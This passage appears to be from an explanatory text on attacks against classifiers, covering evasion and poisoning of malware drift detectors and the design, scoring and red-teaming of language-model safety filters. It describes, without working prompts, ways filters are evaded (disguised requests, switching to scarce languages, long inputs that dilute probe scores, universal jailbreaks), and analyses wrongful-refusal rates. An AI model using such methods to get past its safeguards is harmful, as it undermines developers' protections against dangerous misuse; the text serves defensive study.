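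Li and colleagues suggest running a separate detector for each type of attack and classifying a file as malware if any of them flags it. An attacker would then have to evade every detector, but the false alarms would add up. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless files could together flag up to 2%.

### Attacks on drift detectors

Some security teams use a drift detector alongside the malware classifier. The detector picks out the programs that look least like the training data for an analyst to inspect. To succeed, altered malware must both fool the classifier and look ordinary enough to escape inspection. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested two drift detectors in this role, on Windows and Android programs, with an analyst who could inspect 500 programs.

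Against the Windows classifier alone, heavier manipulation raised the attack's success rate from 77.7% to 100%. When a drift detector called CADE was also in use, making an already heavy manipulation heavier could reduce the attacker's overall success. The classifier labelled the altered malware harmless, but CADE sent it to the analyst because it looked unlike anything in the training data. Similarly, adding more poisoned samples sometimes made a poisoning attack less successful.

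The benefit depended on how the drift detector defines "unusual". CADE measures how far a program is from typical members of each class. The other detector, Transcendent, measures the program's distance from the boundary between the classes, so a very unusual program can pass as typical if it is far enough on the harmless side. Heavy manipulation aimed at the classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

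Yang and colleagues designed each attack against a model of either the classifier or the drift detector, but not both, so an attacker who targeted both might do better. They also assumed that the analyst recognises all malware on inspection. In the poisoning tests, every new training sample came from the attacker, which gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage.

Natural drift could weaken this defence too, because the analyst's time is limited. The Android test month contained 4,103 apps, 406 of them malicious, and the analyst could inspect about 12% of the apps. If a platform update made 500 harmless apps look stranger than the altered malware, those apps would fill the analyst's list, and the analyst would inspect none of the altered malware.

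## Safety filters on language models

Like malware detectors, safety filters on language models have to find rare cases in changing traffic while some users try to evade them. A safety filter is a classifier that screens requests to a model, the model's answers, or both, and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so the filter is a second safeguard.

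### How developers build and score a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic builds its filters. The team starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. A language model writes example requests and answers for each kind, and the team translates and paraphrases them to add variety. The team then trains one classifier on these examples to screen requests and another to screen answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

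The harmless examples are meant to limit wrongful refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a filter by the company Astroware AI, goes further by pairing harmful examples with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary, so the filter can't succeed just by spotting alarming words.

A probe is a cheaper filter, a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their best probes were about as accurate as a full language model used as a filter, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

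Developers judge a filter by its recall, how often it wrongly refuses requests and the computing power it uses. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful refusals below fixed limits, such as 5% of single requests from a public collection of conversations.

### Ten million requests

Suppose a filter with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate screens 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. It catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

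Refusing every flagged request does less harm than having no filter only if answering a harmful request is at least 10.5 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That ratio is easy to accept for requests about biological weapons, but not for mild insults. Closing the account of everyone who triggers a flag would be much harder to justify, since more than nine in ten of them would be innocent.

Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate when they set their thresholds. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, those weights still make one miss count as much as about 1,000 wrongful refusals.

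A second check can remove most of the false alarms. For example, a first check that uses little compute might flag 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, then send the flagged requests to a check that uses more compute instead of refusing them. The second check might catch 96% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly refuse 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | One check | Two checks |
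|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,999 | 500 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 65.5% |

The second check, which takes more compute, runs on only 5% of requests. The example's 0.1% would be hard to achieve, though, because the harmless requests that reach this check are the ones that look most dangerous.

### Languages scarce in the training data

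Many filters perform much worse in languages other than English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested 20 filters and found that they consistently did worse in Southeast Asian languages. They generally did well on clearly safe or clearly harmful prompts that mentioned local festivals, landmarks or public figures, so unfamiliar references seem to matter less than the language itself.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety filters in ten African languages, using two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. Each scenario was set in a country where people speak the language. Nearly half of the dedicated safety filters had an F1 score of 53.1% or less. The score averages over the safe and unsafe classes, so random guessing would get about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful requests, while the others erred mostly by flagging harmless ones.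 A general-purpose language model adapted to African languages scored 90.6%, so the task is feasible.

A filter can have high precision and still miss much of the harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 96% but a recall of only 58% on a benchmark from *PolyGuard* (2025) that covers 17 languages. *PL-Guard* (2025) notes that Llama Guard supports only eight. The high precision is also misleading because it depends on how common harmful prompts are in the benchmark. The published figures imply that about 43% of the test prompts were harmful and that the filter wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful and the filter's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.3%.

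An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm, a spurious feature, because its developers had translated only the harmful examples. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating the harmless examples too. Checking the translations was also difficult. In a trial with Amharic, the language model that checked whether translations had kept their harmful meaning rejected 29 out of 30, although a manual review and a separate check found them accurate.

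The evidence on models' own refusals is more mixed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations from five families in ten languages and found that 22 were most vulnerable in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, whose low failure rates in other languages were not due to misunderstanding the requests. But *TukaBench* (2026) found that prompts in African languages mainly increased responses that neither helped nor refused, so a low rate of harmful answers in those languages is not evidence of safety. Neither study tested separate filters, which may work badly in a language even if the model itself refuses reliably in it.

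### Very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary computer code. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores, which can hide a short harmful request in a long input. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +10, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any input with an average above 0. The request alone averages +10, but adding 900,000 tokens of code lowers the average to about −1, so the probe doesn't flag the input.

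Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a 1,000-token input has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token input has a 59% chance. The probe the team selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

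The last column of the table covers short requests that another language model had disguised.

| How the probe combines scores | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long | Missed, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
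| Weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |

The selected probe nearly eliminated the weakness on long inputs but hardly changed the miss rate on disguised requests. The probe that used the highest scores caught most disguised requests, but it also flagged 1.9% of ordinary short requests, which would mean about 190,000 wrongful refusals per 10 million such requests. The disguised requests were a fixed set, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often. Training on long inputs worked as well as changing the probe's design, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

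Both filters also flagged harmless requests more often when the topic was sensitive. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of legitimate questions about computer security, although its training data included such questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of the ordinary requests and 14.1% of the security questions. It missed 20.7% of disguised requests, fewer than the selected probe did. Using the probe for most requests and Flash for the 8% where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

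### Tests against deliberate misuse

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of filters against people trying to bypass them. The tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and focus mainly on "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field.

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a method that could get a model with a prototype filter to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to use it.

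A later version of the filter raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The system blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks with this filter, compared with 14% without it. Human attackers had tested the prototype, but the later version faced only the automated attacks, so these results don't show that a practical filter could withstand thousands of hours of human effort.

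*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing both on the same system. The final version of the system uses a probe to scan all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. The table compares this version with three others. A serious vulnerability is a method that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

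| System | Filter's cost, previous generation = 100 | Attempts by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version were no better than the previous generation, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated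 tools and considerable effort.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests. If only 1,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 80% of the refusals would be wrong. Wrongful refusals are probably also more common in some subjects than in others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

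### One scarce language, three problems

A language with few training examples can expose a filter to all three threats. Suppose such a language accounts for 1% of the 10 million requests and 1% of the harmful ones. Suppose also that the filter has 50% recall and a 3% false-positive rate in this language, compared with 95% and 0.1% in the others.

| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
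|---|---|---|
| Scarce language is 1% of traffic | 946 of 1,000 | 12,899 |
| Its share of harmless requests grows to 10% | 946 of 1,000 | 38,996 |
| Everyone with a harmful request switches to it | 500 of 1,000 | 12,899 |

The first row shows structural class imbalance in the training data. The overall figures look normal, with a recall of 94.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.13%, but honest speakers of the scarce language are 30 times as likely as others to trigger a false alarm. In the second row, the service becomes popular in a new country, and this natural distribution shift triples the number of false alarms. In the third row, attackers exploit the weakness and recall falls by almost half. Recall could fall similarly without attackers if harmful requests rose in a country where people speak the language, so the developer would need the tests described earlier to find the cause.

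Attackers gain from switching languages only if the model gives useful answers in the new language. *TukaBench* suggests that models often don't, but this isn't a reliable safeguard. Failures to engage were less common with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o, although GPT-5.2 also gave fewer harmful answers.

### Which remedies help with what

Better training data for the scarce language helps with all three problems. Suppose recall in the example rose from 50% to 90% and the false-positive rate fell from 3% to 0.3%. Honest speakers would then trigger a tenth as many false alarms, and growth in their numbers would have less effect on the filter's performance. Attackers who switched to that language would lower recall by about five points instead of 45. Better data in that language would not stop an attacker who disguises a request in English.

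Azime and colleagues trained a filter with 270 million parameters that was competitive with one over 30 times its size. Translation alone may not be enough, because machine translation is poor for many Southeast Asian languages and translated data often leave out local topics (*SEA-Guard*, 2026). For languages without labelled data, *CREST* (2025) proposes grouping 100 languages by similarity and training on 13 widely used ones. This assumes that what a filter learns in one language carries over to other languages in the same group.

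For safety filters too, moving the threshold only trades missed harmful content against false alarms. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that lets the user choose between a strict mode, which treats borderline content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. In a language where the filter can barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones, neither mode would work well.

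A second check can help with all three problems, but only for requests that reach it. If the first check catches half of the harmful requests in a language, the two checks together can't catch more than half. A developer could instead send every request in that language straight to the second check. In the two-check example, this would increase the second check's workload by about a fifth. The change would be worthwhile only if the second check worked better in that language than the first. That is plausible, because general-purpose models outperformed dedicated filters in Azime and colleagues' tests.

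Redesigning a probe for long inputs addresses one natural shift but does little against attackers, as the results for disguised requests show. Paying people to attack a filter mainly addresses deliberate misuse. A bounty programme run mostly in English could miss a weakness in Amharic, and an overall refusal rate would hide how that weakness affects Amharic speakers. Developers therefore also need to measure recall, false alarms and resistance to attack separately for each language. *BabelSafe* (2026) uses all three measures to compare 11 multilingual filters.
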